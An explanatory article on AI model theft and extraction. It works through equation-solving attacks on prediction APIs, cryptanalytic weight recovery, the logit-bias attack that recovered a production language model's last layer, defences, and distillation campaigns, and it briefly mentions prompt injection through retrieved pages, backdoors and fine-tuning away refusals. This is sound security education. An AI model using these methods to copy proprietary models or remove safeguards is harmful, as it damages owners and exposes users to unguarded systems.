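# Model Theft and Model Extraction as a Category of AI Security Threats

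## What counts as a model, and what it means to steal one

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Model theft is copying such a program without its owner's permission. A thief can copy the numbers themselves, for instance by breaking into the server that holds them, or can ask the model many questions and build an imitation from the answers. Either way, the owner still has the original and may never learn that a copy exists.

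Model theft belongs to a wider family of attacks on systems that learn from data. Two organisations have done much to name and classify these attacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that writes security standards, and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security.

### The parts of a deployed model

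In the narrow sense, a model consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, what each layer computes from its input, and how the layers connect. The weights are the learned numbers used in those computations. Together, the architecture *f* and weights *θ* define a function that turns an input *x* into an output *y* = *f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*). Someone who has both *f* and *θ* can run the model on their own machines, while someone who has only *f* would have to repeat the training.

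A usable product contains more than the model. The developer usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's input. Many products also look up documents when the user asks a question and add them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The answer then depends on the system prompt *s*, the retrieved documents *d* and the question *x*, so *y* = *f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*, *d*, *x*). The user reaches the product through an interface, either a web page or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests). The training data is no longer used once the model is running, though it has left traces in *θ*. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* summarizes the distinction as "The model is not the system". A finding about the security of a model does not automatically hold for the application, the retrieval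 layer or the tools around it.

An imaginary company sells medical advice through a chatbot. It downloaded a general-purpose base model from another firm and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on consultation notes from partner clinics. Its staff wrote a system prompt that forbids advice on lethal doses and sends emergencies to a hospital. They connected the model to a library of drug leaflets, some of which come from outside websites, and they run the system on rented cloud servers. Patients use a web page, and a few insurers use the API.

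Different thieves would want different parts of this. A competitor would want the fine-tuned weights or, failing that, a model that gives the same answers. A blackmailer would prefer the consultation notes. A start-up that already has a decent model might settle for the system prompt. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that system prompts are often the product of careful work and can matter for security. Only the competitor is trying to steal the model. Losing the notes or the prompt is usually classed as a disclosure of sensitive data. For the prompt, that classification is partly a matter of convention, because a long, well-tuned prompt shapes what the product does, and a rival who copies it gets some of the product.

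"The owner" can also be several parties, as in this example. OWASP distinguishes customers who use a hosted model, customers who run a model from an outside source, and organisations that train or adapt one. Real products often combine all three, so OWASP recommends that a company record who is responsible for each component. The medical company owns its fine-tuned weights but did not make the base model, and it depends on a cloud provider to guard the machines that store the weights.

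### Security properties, and the words threat, vulnerability and risk

NIST's glossary entry *INFOSEC* defines information security as the protection of information and information systems to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability, the standard terms for what an attack can damage. NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, Standards for Security Categorization* (2004), written for US federal agencies, defines the loss of each. A loss of confidentiality is the unauthorised disclosure of information, a loss of integrity is its unauthorised modification or destruction, and a loss of availability is the disruption of access to it or use of it.

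By these definitions, the theft of a model is only a loss of confidentiality. The medical company's weights are still on its servers, unaltered, and patients still get their answers. The theft of the consultation notes is also a loss of confidentiality, so the three properties alone aren't enough to distinguish the two thefts.

The rating scheme in FIPS 199 illustrates this blind spot. An agency rates the potential impact of losing each property as low, moderate or high for every type of information a system handles. The system then receives the highest of those ratings for each property. Suppose the medical company did the same. The drug leaflets would rate low for confidentiality, since anyone may read them, and high for integrity, since a wrong dose can kill. The notes and the weights might both rate high for confidentiality, the notes because disclosure could harm patients and the weights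 because it could cause financial loss. The system would then rate high for confidentiality, and nobody could tell from that rating whether it came from the notes or the weights.

NIST's glossary most often defines a *threat* as any circumstance or event with the potential to harm an organisation or individuals through means such as unauthorised access, disclosure or modification. It usually defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger, and *risk* as a measure of the extent to which something is threatened, typically a function of the harm an event would cause and the likelihood of that event. For the medical company, a competitor's attempt to harvest its answers is a threat, an API with no limit on the number of requests is a vulnerability, and the risk depends on how likely the attempt is and how much business the company would lose.

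People do not keep to these definitions, even in NIST's own publications. The glossary collects more than twenty definitions of "threat" from different documents. Most differ only slightly in wording, but one defines a threat as "the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event occurring", which is half of the other entry's definition of risk. So readers can't tell from the titles alone whether a list of "threats" and a list of "risks" contain the same items.

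### Goal, route, access and knowledge

It helps to describe an attack by separate features, because people often use the name of one to stand for the whole attack.

The goal is what the attacker wants to achieve. OWASP groups goals under the verbs disclose, deceive and disrupt, which roughly match the three security properties. For generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), Vassilev and colleagues add misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

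OWASP separates an attacker's goal from the route used to reach it. Its matrix has one column for the asset and the kind of harm, and another for the attack surface, where the attacker makes contact. For the confidentiality of the model, the matrix lists three attack surfaces. An attacker can use the running model and collect its inputs and outputs, break into the deployed system, or break into the engineering environment where developers build the model. Training data can also be exposed in more than one way. An attacker can steal it from a database during development, or can learn something about it later by feeding a person's details into the finished model and studying the output.

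Access is which parts of the system the attacker can use or change. With query access, an attacker can send inputs and read the outputs, as any customer can. Vassilev and colleagues note that some services return only the text, others also return the probabilities the model assigned to the words, and some let the user adjust how the model chooses among them. Other attackers can insert or alter training examples, edit documents the model will later retrieve, or change the weights. Vassilev and colleagues call this last ability model control. Anyone with a copy of the weights has it, and customers who can fine-tune a hosted model have it to some extent.

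Attacks differ in how much the attacker already knows about the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the interface returns. Grey-box attacks fall anywhere in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the white-box assumption is very strong and say researchers use it mainly to test defences against the worst case. They consider black-box attacks the most practical because these need only the interfaces that ordinary users have.

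An attacker can know a lot about a model while having little access to it. A former engineer of the medical company, for example, may remember the architecture in detail but have only a customer's login. The company also built on a base model that others can download, so a stranger who guesses which one it was starts with the architecture and a rough version of the weights, and is a grey-box attacker without having stolen anything.

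### Four kinds of attack on one service

Four categories of threat recur in discussions of AI security: model theft, sensitive data disclosure, manipulation and insecure supply chains. The medical company could suffer any of them.

A competitor might steal a company's medical-advice model by sending the chatbot tens of thousands of symptom descriptions and training its own model on the replies. A contractor with a password to the storage server might copy the weight file in an afternoon. The competitor's model would only resemble the original, while the contractor's would be an exact copy, but each would have a medical-advice model that the company never agreed to share.

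As an example of disclosure, suppose the consultation notes came partly from a study of patients with a rare disease. An attacker who has a neighbour's details can try to find out whether the neighbour's record was in the training set, an attack known as membership inference. Training lowers a model's error on the examples it learns from, so an unusually low error on one record suggests that the record was among them. Vassilev and colleagues use such a study to show why membership alone can be private, because if every patient in the study has the disease, confirming that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The attacker learns this without copying or changing the model.

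Manipulation changes what the model does. Someone might edit an outside web page that feeds the leaflet library, hiding an instruction to recommend a particular supplement. The model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so text the company meant as reference material can act as a command. An attacker could also plant false notes in the training data, or a user could write prompts that get around the chatbot's refusal to discuss lethal doses.

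An insecure supply chain exposes the company to harm through something it got from somebody else. The firm that supplied the base model, or an intruder at that firm, might have planted a backdoor, so that a certain phrase makes the model give dangerous advice while it behaves normally on all other inputs. The company can't safely assume that its own fine-tuning will remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted through later fine-tuning, and other work in which they persisted through additional safety training.

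But the backdoor is also a case of manipulation. The medical company's model gives advice that its owner did not intend, which is exactly what happened with the doctored web page. The categories overlap because they answer different questions. "Theft", "disclosure" and "manipulation" each name an outcome, while "supply chain" names a route and leaves open what happened at the end of it. Setting the two side by side for a few events makes this plainer:

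| Event at the medical company | Outcome | Route |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor trains a model on harvested answers | Theft | Customer interface |
| A contractor copies the weight file | Theft | Insider access |
| A tampered software library sends the weights to an outsider | Theft | Supply chain |
| A stranger confirms that a neighbour's record was in the training data | Disclosure | Customer interface |
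| A doctored web page changes the advice | Manipulation | Retrieved documents |
| The base model arrives with a backdoor | Manipulation | Supply chain |

If the tampered library is filed under a single heading, the record omits either the theft of the company's model or the supplier's weakness that allowed it. The two call for different responses, probably from different people. OWASP's matrix avoids some of this problem by treating the supply chain as an attack surface. But it has a separate entry only for supply-chain attacks that corrupt a model's behaviour, not for those that steal a model, so the tampered library would fall into a catch-all row for threats to any asset.

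The four categories also don't cover an attacker who floods the chatbot with compute-intensive requests until it stops responding. This attacker steals, discloses and alters nothing, and doesn't need to compromise a supplier.

### Why theft matters

The most obvious harm is to the owner's investment. OWASP says that training a large general-purpose model can cost millions of dollars and takes deep expertise and vast amounts of data. A thief gets the same model for only what the theft costs. The medical company has a smaller investment at risk, because anyone could have downloaded the base model. It stands to lose the value of the clinics' notes and of the work its staff put into the fine-tuning.

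A second harm falls on other people. While the model runs on the company's servers, the company can log suspicious questions, limit how fast they arrive and close an account. It can't do any of this with a copy on somebody else's machine. A thief who takes *θ* gets *f*<sub>*θ*</sub> without *s*, which contained the rule about lethal doses. If the developers trained some refusals into the weights, the thief now has model control and can train them out. Vassilev and colleagues list this as a separate attack called fine-tuning circumvention. How much danger the theft adds depends on what else is available. If the base model is already free to download, a criminal who wants an unguarded chatbot has less need to steal this one.

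A stolen model can also help the thief attack the original. Vassilev and colleagues write that model extraction, their term for recovering a model's architecture and parameters, "is often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks". Someone who can only query the medical chatbot has to work without seeing inside the model, and the company can see every attempt in its logs. With a copy, the same person can try thousands of manipulative inputs in private, look inside the model to see why one of them nearly worked, and send the real service only the version that succeeds. OWASP similarly describes an intruder who steals a model from the development environment, experiments on it and then uses the finished input on the deployed system. It adds that a similar model can also work, which widens the problem considerably, because an attacker with only a customer's account can hope to build one.

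## Copying a model by querying it

Every answer a model gives through an API reveals something about the model. Query-based extraction means collecting enough answers to work out the model's weights, or to build a substitute that behaves much like it. For the simplest models, this takes a few dozen queries and some school algebra. Published attacks on large language models recover only a small fraction of the weights, but imitating a model's behaviour is much easier than recovering its weights.

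### Solving for the weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, began with logistic regression, a common method for sorting things into two classes. A logistic regression multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant *β*, and squeezes the total *z* into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

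*z* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*d*</sub>*x*<sub>*d*</sub> + *β*  and  *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Anyone can reverse the squeezing, because *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). An attacker who chose the input and received *p* therefore has a linear equation in which only the weights and the constant are unknown. With *d* features there are *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are enough, as long as no query's equation follows from the others.

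Suppose the medical company also sells a small tool that estimates the probability that a patient needs a doctor. It uses two features, degrees of fever above 37 °C (*x*<sub>1</sub>) and days of illness (*x*<sub>2</sub>). Its secret numbers are *w*<sub>1</sub> = 1.2, *w*<sub>2</sub> = 0.5 and *β* = −2. An attacker sends three inputs:

| Input (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) | Probability returned | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | Equation |
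|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1192 | −2.00 | *β* = −2.00 |
| (1, 0) | 0.3100 | −0.80 | *w*<sub>1</sub> + *β* = −0.80 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.50 | *w*<sub>2</sub> + *β* = −1.50 |

Subtracting the top line from the other two gives *w*<sub>1</sub> = 1.20 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = 0.50. The attacker can now calculate any patient's score without paying for another query. A patient with two degrees of fever and three days of illness, for example, scores 87%. Any three inputs would have worked unless they lay on a straight line. From (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), for instance, the attacker could calculate the sum of the two weights but not each weight separately.

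Tramèr and colleagues used queries to copy logistic regressions trained on public datasets. They recovered every model, with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's prices at the time, that came to less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the amount of training data. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on two live services, Amazon and BigML. On Amazon, they copied a digit-reading model with 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

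Neural networks and decision trees took more work. The equations for a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns can't be solved directly, so the researchers fitted the unknowns numerically. The copy agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs after 2,225 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125. A decision tree, which sends each input down a series of branches to an answer, has no smooth formula to solve, but BigML returned confidence values so precise that a value often identified the branch it came from. By changing one feature at a time and watching for the value to jump, the researchers mapped a tree with 26 end points in 1,150 queries.

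### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy of a larger model is usually imperfect, and then it matters what the copy gets right. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separated two measures. Write *f*(*x*) for the class the victim model chooses, *g*(*x*) for the class the copy chooses, and *y* for the correct answer. Then

accuracy = Pr<sub>(*x*, *y*) ~ *D*</sub> [ *g*(*x*) = *y* ]

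fidelity = Pr<sub>*x* ~ *D*′</sub> [ *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) ]

Here *D* is the mix of cases that the task produces, and *D*′ is the mix of inputs the attacker cares about. Accuracy is how well the copy agrees with the correct answers, and fidelity is how well it agrees with the victim model. The strictest goal is functional equivalence, where the two models give the same output on every possible input.

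A copy's fidelity and accuracy can differ. If the victim answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a copy that disagrees with it only on the ten it got wrong has 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy. A copy that disagrees on ten other questions has the same fidelity but only 80% accuracy. A functionally equivalent copy has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, because it repeats all the victim's mistakes.

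Jagielski and colleagues describe two motives for copying a model, theft and reconnaissance. A competitor who steals a model to sell medical advice wants accuracy and has no use for the original's mistakes. In reconnaissance, the attacker is preparing a further attack, such as finding inputs that fool the original or testing whether a person's record was in its training data, and wants a copy that makes the same mistakes with the same confidence.

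Experiments suggest that matching a victim model's accuracy is easier than matching its individual predictions. The attacker collects unlabelled examples, asks the victim to label some, and trains a new model on the result. In one test, the victim read house numbers from photographs with 97.4% accuracy after training on about 73,000 labelled images. The attacker had the same images without the labels. With only 250 labels from the victim, and a training method that also learns from unlabelled images, the copy reached 95.8%.

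Fidelity stopped improving sooner. On a dataset of small pictures of clothing, copies trained on the victim's labels agreed with it on about 93.4% of ordinary test images, but on only 60% of random noise images. Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. Even when the attacker used the victim's random settings, fidelity on the test images rose only to 93.7%, because the graphics processors also add some randomness. An attacker who wants something close to functional equivalence has to recover the weights directly.

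### Recovering the weights of a neural network

An attacker can't recover a model's exact weights from queries alone, because different weights can produce the same outputs. In a common type of network, for example, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out of it leaves every output unchanged. This doesn't prevent copying, since the attacker can realistically aim for any set of weights that gives the same outputs.

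A common type of neural network uses a function called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Plotted against its input, the network's output is made of straight pieces joined at kinks, and each kink marks an input at which one neuron turns on or off. For example, if a neuron computes 3 × ReLU(2*t* − 4) + 1, an attacker who raises *t* step by step sees the output stay at 1 until *t* = 2 and then climb by 6 for every unit of *t*. The kink's position gives the ratio of the neuron's constant to its weight, and the change in slope gives the product of the incoming and outgoing weights. In a network with many inputs, the attacker measures the change in slope along each input to find all the neuron's incoming weights up to a common factor.

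When other neurons contribute slopes of their own, the attacker cannot tell from outputs near the kink whether a neuron switches on or off there. The attacker has to use information from elsewhere in the network to determine the sign of the neuron's weights. Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer, given outputs in 64-bit precision.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treated the weights like a secret key and borrowed methods from code-breaking. Its attack extracted a digit-reading network with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about three million queries (2<sup>21.5</sup>). The copy's worst error on any input was 2<sup>−25</sup>, or about 0.00000003, but the computing time grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez,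 Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced the exponential step with one that runs in polynomial time. In an attack on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters, the new step took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

Later researchers studied attackers who see only the predicted class, without numerical outputs. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) reported the first functionally equivalent extraction in this setting. Their attack worked on networks of up to 100,000 parameters and took several hours on a single processor core. A team that included Carlini and the cryptographer Adi Shamir followed with *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024). Ito, Miura and Todo disputed the polynomial-time claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model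 Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). They found that neurons active for almost every input can block the attack, because they rarely switch off and so rarely show a kink, and that the difficulty grows exponentially with depth.

Some networks would take too many queries to extract from their outputs alone. Jagielski and colleagues proved that a network's output can be non-zero only in a region of the input space so small that finding it takes on the order of *p*<sup>*k*</sup> queries, where *p* is the number of values each input can take and the network is 3*k* neurons wide. With 8-bit pixels (*p* = 256) and *k* = 10, that is about 10<sup>24</sup> queries. This is a worst case built for the proof, and the successful attacks show that many trained networks are far easier to extract. Still, any claim of efficient extraction rests on assumptions about the victim model.

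In 2024, Carlini and colleagues listed several reasons why these attacks did not carry over to commercial language models. Language models take words as input, so an attacker cannot change the input by a tiny amount to look for a kink. They also contain components the attacks cannot handle, return outputs of limited precision, and are far larger than any model yet extracted, and most do not use ReLUs. Later work has weakened some of these barriers. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drop the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture, and other cryptographers have extended the attacks to activation functions smoother than the ReLU.

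A model's size remains a large barrier to copying it through queries. The image classifier that Canales-Martínez and colleagues attacked had about 1.2 million parameters. A language model with 65 billion has more than 50,000 times as many.

### One layer of a commercial language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, avoided most of these difficulties by starting at the other end of the model, with its last layer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a hidden vector *u* of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer multiplies *u* by a matrix *W* to produce a score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

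*z* = *W* *u*

The model then converts the scores, known as logits, into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's LLaMA models, for instance, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192.

A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 4 illustrates the weakness. Its last layer turns a hidden vector (*a*, *b*) into the four scores (*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, 2*a* − *b*). One prompt produces the hidden vector (1, 0) and the scores (1, 0, 1, 2). Another produces (0, 1) and the scores (0, 1, 1, −1). A third produces (3, 2) and the scores (3, 2, 5, 4), which equal three times the first set of scores plus twice the second. The attacker never sees the hidden vectors, but can infer that the width is 2 because the scores for every further prompt are also a weighted sum of the first two sets.

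In general, if the scores from *n* prompts are the columns of a matrix *Q*, and the corresponding hidden vectors are the columns of a matrix *U*, then *Q* = *W* *U*. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors, and *W* has *h* columns, so the rank of *Q* is at most *h*. It equals *h* once the attacker has sent enough varied prompts, provided that the model uses its full width.

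Computers round their numbers, so in practice no response is an exact mixture of others. The attacker computes the singular values of *Q*, which measure how much of the data lies along each independent direction, and looks for the point where they drop sharply. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The method estimated the width to within one on five of six open models. It gave 757 instead of 768 for GPT-2 Small, which the researchers traced to the model effectively using only 757 of its dimensions.

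The same calculation gives *W*, up to an unknown *h* × *h* matrix *G*. *G* can't be recovered from the scores, because *W* *G* multiplied by *G*<sup>−1</sup>*u* gives the same scores as *W* multiplied by *u*.

No commercial API returned the full list of scores, but OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers steer the output by adding a bias to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues combined these features by adding a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was already most likely. If *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the log-probability returned for a boosted token and *y*<sub>*R*</sub> is that of the originally most likely token, then their scores before the bias, *z*<sub>*i*</sub> and *z*<sub>*R*</sub>, satisfy *z*<sub>*i*</sub> − *z*<sub>*R*</sub> = *y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *y*<sub>*R*</sub> − *B*.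 Repeating this across the vocabulary recovers every score relative to *z*<sub>*R*</sub>, which is enough for the rank argument.

With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
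| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The evidence for recovering the whole layer covers fewer models. According to one passage in the paper, the full attack worked on all five models, but the results table marks it as carried out only on ada and babbage and gives estimated costs for the rest. For those two models, the recovered weights matched the real ones almost exactly, apart from the unknown matrix *G*.

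In a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, the last layer is a 32,000 by 8,192 matrix that holds about 262 million of them, or 0.4%. Someone who has only this layer can't produce a sentence, because they lack the rest of the model, which turns a prompt into a hidden vector. The layer's width gives a hint of the model's overall size, which companies often keep secret. Carlini and colleagues saw no other immediate practical consequences, and "no obvious methodology" for extracting layers beyond the last, because the model is non-linear.

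*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) argues that the obstacle to copying deeper layers would remain even with better techniques, because a model's outputs depend on a deeper layer only through the inputs that reach it. In a toy network with a width of 64, whose inputs varied in only eight directions, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix without affecting any output, so queries could not recover those weights. The experiments used only toy models, and Khilar acknowledges that it is unknown how much of a real language model is hidden in this way. A thief might not need the original weights, though, because a different set that gives the same answers would work just as well.

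### What is possible now

Zhao, Gong and Li (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, divide model extraction into the extraction of a model's functionality, training data and prompts, so their term includes attacks that other authors classify as disclosure of sensitive data. *JudgeStealer* (2026) covers only extraction of the model itself and distinguishes functionality extraction, which imitates behaviour, from component extraction, which recovers weights or architectural details. The attack by Carlini and colleagues is a component extraction.

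Component extraction from large commercial models has probably become harder since 2024. It needs scores or something close to them, and according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), OpenAI was by then the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, for a handful of models and through workarounds. However, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and Moitra that an attacker who can make conditional queries can learn any low-rank language model in polynomial time. Polynomial time can still be too long to be practical, and the proof is not a demonstration on a commercial model.

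Functionality extraction requires only text. Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared six methods under equal conditions in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026). The victim was an open model with 70 billion parameters, the copy started from a related model with 8 billion, and each method had 1,000 queries. They measured accuracy on six standard tests, and fidelity with a score for how closely the copy's answers resemble the victim's. Methods with nearly equal accuracy again differed widely in fidelity. Training on the victim's complete answers gave an average accuracy of 61.1% and a fidelity of 0.337, while a method that kept only the short final answers gave 61.05% and 0.073.

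These figures do not prove that 1,000 queries transferred much ability. The 8-billion-parameter model was already a capable assistant, and the main comparison does not include its score from before the attack. When Liu and colleagues varied the budget from 100 to 10,000 queries, accuracy under plain training on the answers barely changed, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability. Commercial imitation uses far more answers.

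As of late 2026, an attacker with ordinary access to a large language model can imitate parts of its behaviour, and can recover its width and last layer if the interface reveals enough about the model's output scores. None of this research has come close to recovering all of such a model's weights through its API.

### What the defences cost

The obvious defence is to return less detailed output. If the company in the fever example rounds its probabilities to two decimals, the attacker receives 0.12, 0.31 and 0.18. Solving the same equations with these values gives weights of 1.19 and 0.48 and a constant of −1.99. For the patient with two degrees of fever and three days of illness, the copy predicts 86% where the original gives 87%. In their experiments, Tramèr and colleagues similarly found that rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the equation-solving attack. Rounding to two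 or three decimals weakened it, but it still performed far better than attacks that use only the chosen class.

If the company returns only "see a doctor" or "stay at home", without the probability, all three of the attacker's inputs produce "stay at home". The attacker then has to search for the boundary between the two answers. With no days of illness, the answer changes at 1.67 degrees of fever, and with no fever it changes after four days. Those two points fix the ratios between the weights and the constant, which is enough to reproduce every yes-or-no answer. For models of this kind, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average instead of 41. Hiding the probabilities made the attack about fifty times more expensive, but it had originally cost only a few cents. It also took the probabilities away from honest customers who needed them.

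Limiting the precision of a model's outputs also makes cryptanalytic attacks harder, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) finds that it does not generally prevent them. The paper reports breaking a defence by Kurian and Aysu that builds protection into the network's training and that researchers had believed effective.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much each feature of the interface helped their attacks on language models. Their best attack needed a quarter of a query per score when it could use both the bias and the log-probabilities, and 3.7 queries per score when it could use only the bias. Even with the bias alone, it recovered the scores to 18 bits of precision. Removing the bias would stop these attacks, but customers use it to control what the model writes. The researchers suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden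 tokens, or refusing any request that uses the bias and the log-probabilities together.

After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs along these lines to block it or make it more expensive. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt, a combination that would have made the attack even cheaper. Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same leak in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), and concluded that the more effective protections either interfere with permitted uses or are expensive to build. They did not think providers needed to change their practices, because customers can use the leak to check whether a provider has quietly altered a model.

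Adding noise to the scores protects some secrets better than others. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack still recovered the correct width at every noise level tested. A provider can also disguise the width. Carlini and colleagues padded the last layer of GPT-2 Small so that the model appeared to be 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768.

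How much a rate limit helps depends on what the thief wants. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extracting the whole last layer of a gpt-3.5-turbo model would take up to 400 million queries. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a minute per customer, that would take about nine months. Collecting the 1,000 answers in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues would take one minute, and the fever tool could be copied before the limit applied. A more targeted limit would cap the number of biased queries about any single prompt. To enforce it, the provider would have to record everyone's queries and pool them across accounts, since an attacker can open several. Carlini and colleagues warn that such a pool is itself a privacy risk.

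Query detection means monitoring the questions sent to a model for signs of an extraction attempt. Liu and colleagues tested detectors that learn what ordinary batches of questions look like and flag batches that differ. Two of them detected an attack that generates its questions from templates and follow-ups, but they could hardly distinguish ordinary use from an attack that drew its questions from a fixed pool of real user requests and standard test questions. Detectors analyse only the questions, and an attacker can ask normal ones. If the company tightens its threshold to catch such an attacker, it will also start flagging honest customers.

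A provider can also alter the model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy. Liu and colleagues tested three such methods, with a 72-billion-parameter victim model and a 7-billion-parameter student model. One limited the attack that generates its own questions but had little effect on two other attacks. Another gave mixed results. The third, which rewrites the victim's reasoning, lowered the copies' performance more consistently, but only modestly.

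Watermarks are meant to detect copying rather than prevent it. The provider hides a statistical pattern in its answers and hopes that any model trained on them (a "student") will pick up the pattern, so that a detector can find it later. Liu and colleagues tested three watermarks and saw little change in the students' accuracy or fidelity, but the pattern often failed to carry over. One watermark frequently left no signal in the student, and another sometimes moved the detector's score in the wrong direction.

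Where a watermark did survive, the thief could weaken it by rewriting the answers before training, but this also made the student less accurate. For one watermark, automatic paraphrasing cut the student's fidelity from 0.377 to 0.173 and its accuracy from 58.1% to 56.1%. Translating the answers into French and back cut fidelity to 0.088 and accuracy to 48.6%. A thief who cares only about accuracy would probably accept the loss from paraphrasing.

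Ownership tests examine a suspect model after the alleged theft. The benchmark's test asks the victim and suspect models the same probing questions and measures how much their answers agree. It worked for one kind of extraction. For two others, it did not reliably rank stolen copies above unrelated models, so its results could support a false accusation as easily as a true one.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* proposes a sharper test, based on the same last layer that Carlini and colleagues extracted. Language models usually rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, so their scores lie on the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse. Each model has its own ellipse, which acts as a signature and can identify the model with high certainty even if its provider didn't add one deliberately. But changing the model's parameters erases the signature,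 and a student trained only on answers has its own last layer. The test would therefore catch only someone who runs the original weights behind an API that returns log-probabilities, and a thief would have good reason to disable those.

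## Training a rival model on another model's answers

Distillation trains a student model on the answers of another model, called the teacher. The student ends up with its own weights, which suits a competitor who wants a product to sell and doesn't care how the original works inside. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, treats distillation as authorised if it takes place within one company or under a permissive licence. Distillation without permission is model theft, at least in the broad sense of the term. A distillation campaign is unauthorised distillation on a large scale.

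### From prompts to a trained student

Suppose a competitor of the medical company wants its own chatbot. It has a general-purpose base model but needs examples of good medical advice. It starts by choosing its questions, because the student model will mostly learn what they cover. Ten thousand questions about coughs, for example, will teach the model little about blood tests.

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example prompt, based on ones sent to Anthropic's Claude models, that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. A single request like this looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, look like a distillation attack.

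The competitor then collects the answers and, if it can, the reasoning behind them. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace can contain information that the final answer leaves out, as OpenAI notes in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The medical chatbot might tell a patient only to see a doctor today, while its trace lists a fever with a stiff neck as a possible sign of meningitis. A student trained on the answer alone has to infer which symptom mattered. Providers therefore often hide the trace or show only a summary, and distillers look for substitutes. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

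Before training, the competitor throws out duplicates, refusals and bad answers. If a computer can check the answers, as with arithmetic or program code, this filtering can make the training set more accurate than the teacher. A teacher might solve only 70% of a set of problems, but the competitor can train the student on just the correct solutions.

Fine-tuning then adjusts the student's weights *θ* to make the remaining answers more probable. With *N* prompts, the usual objective is to minimise

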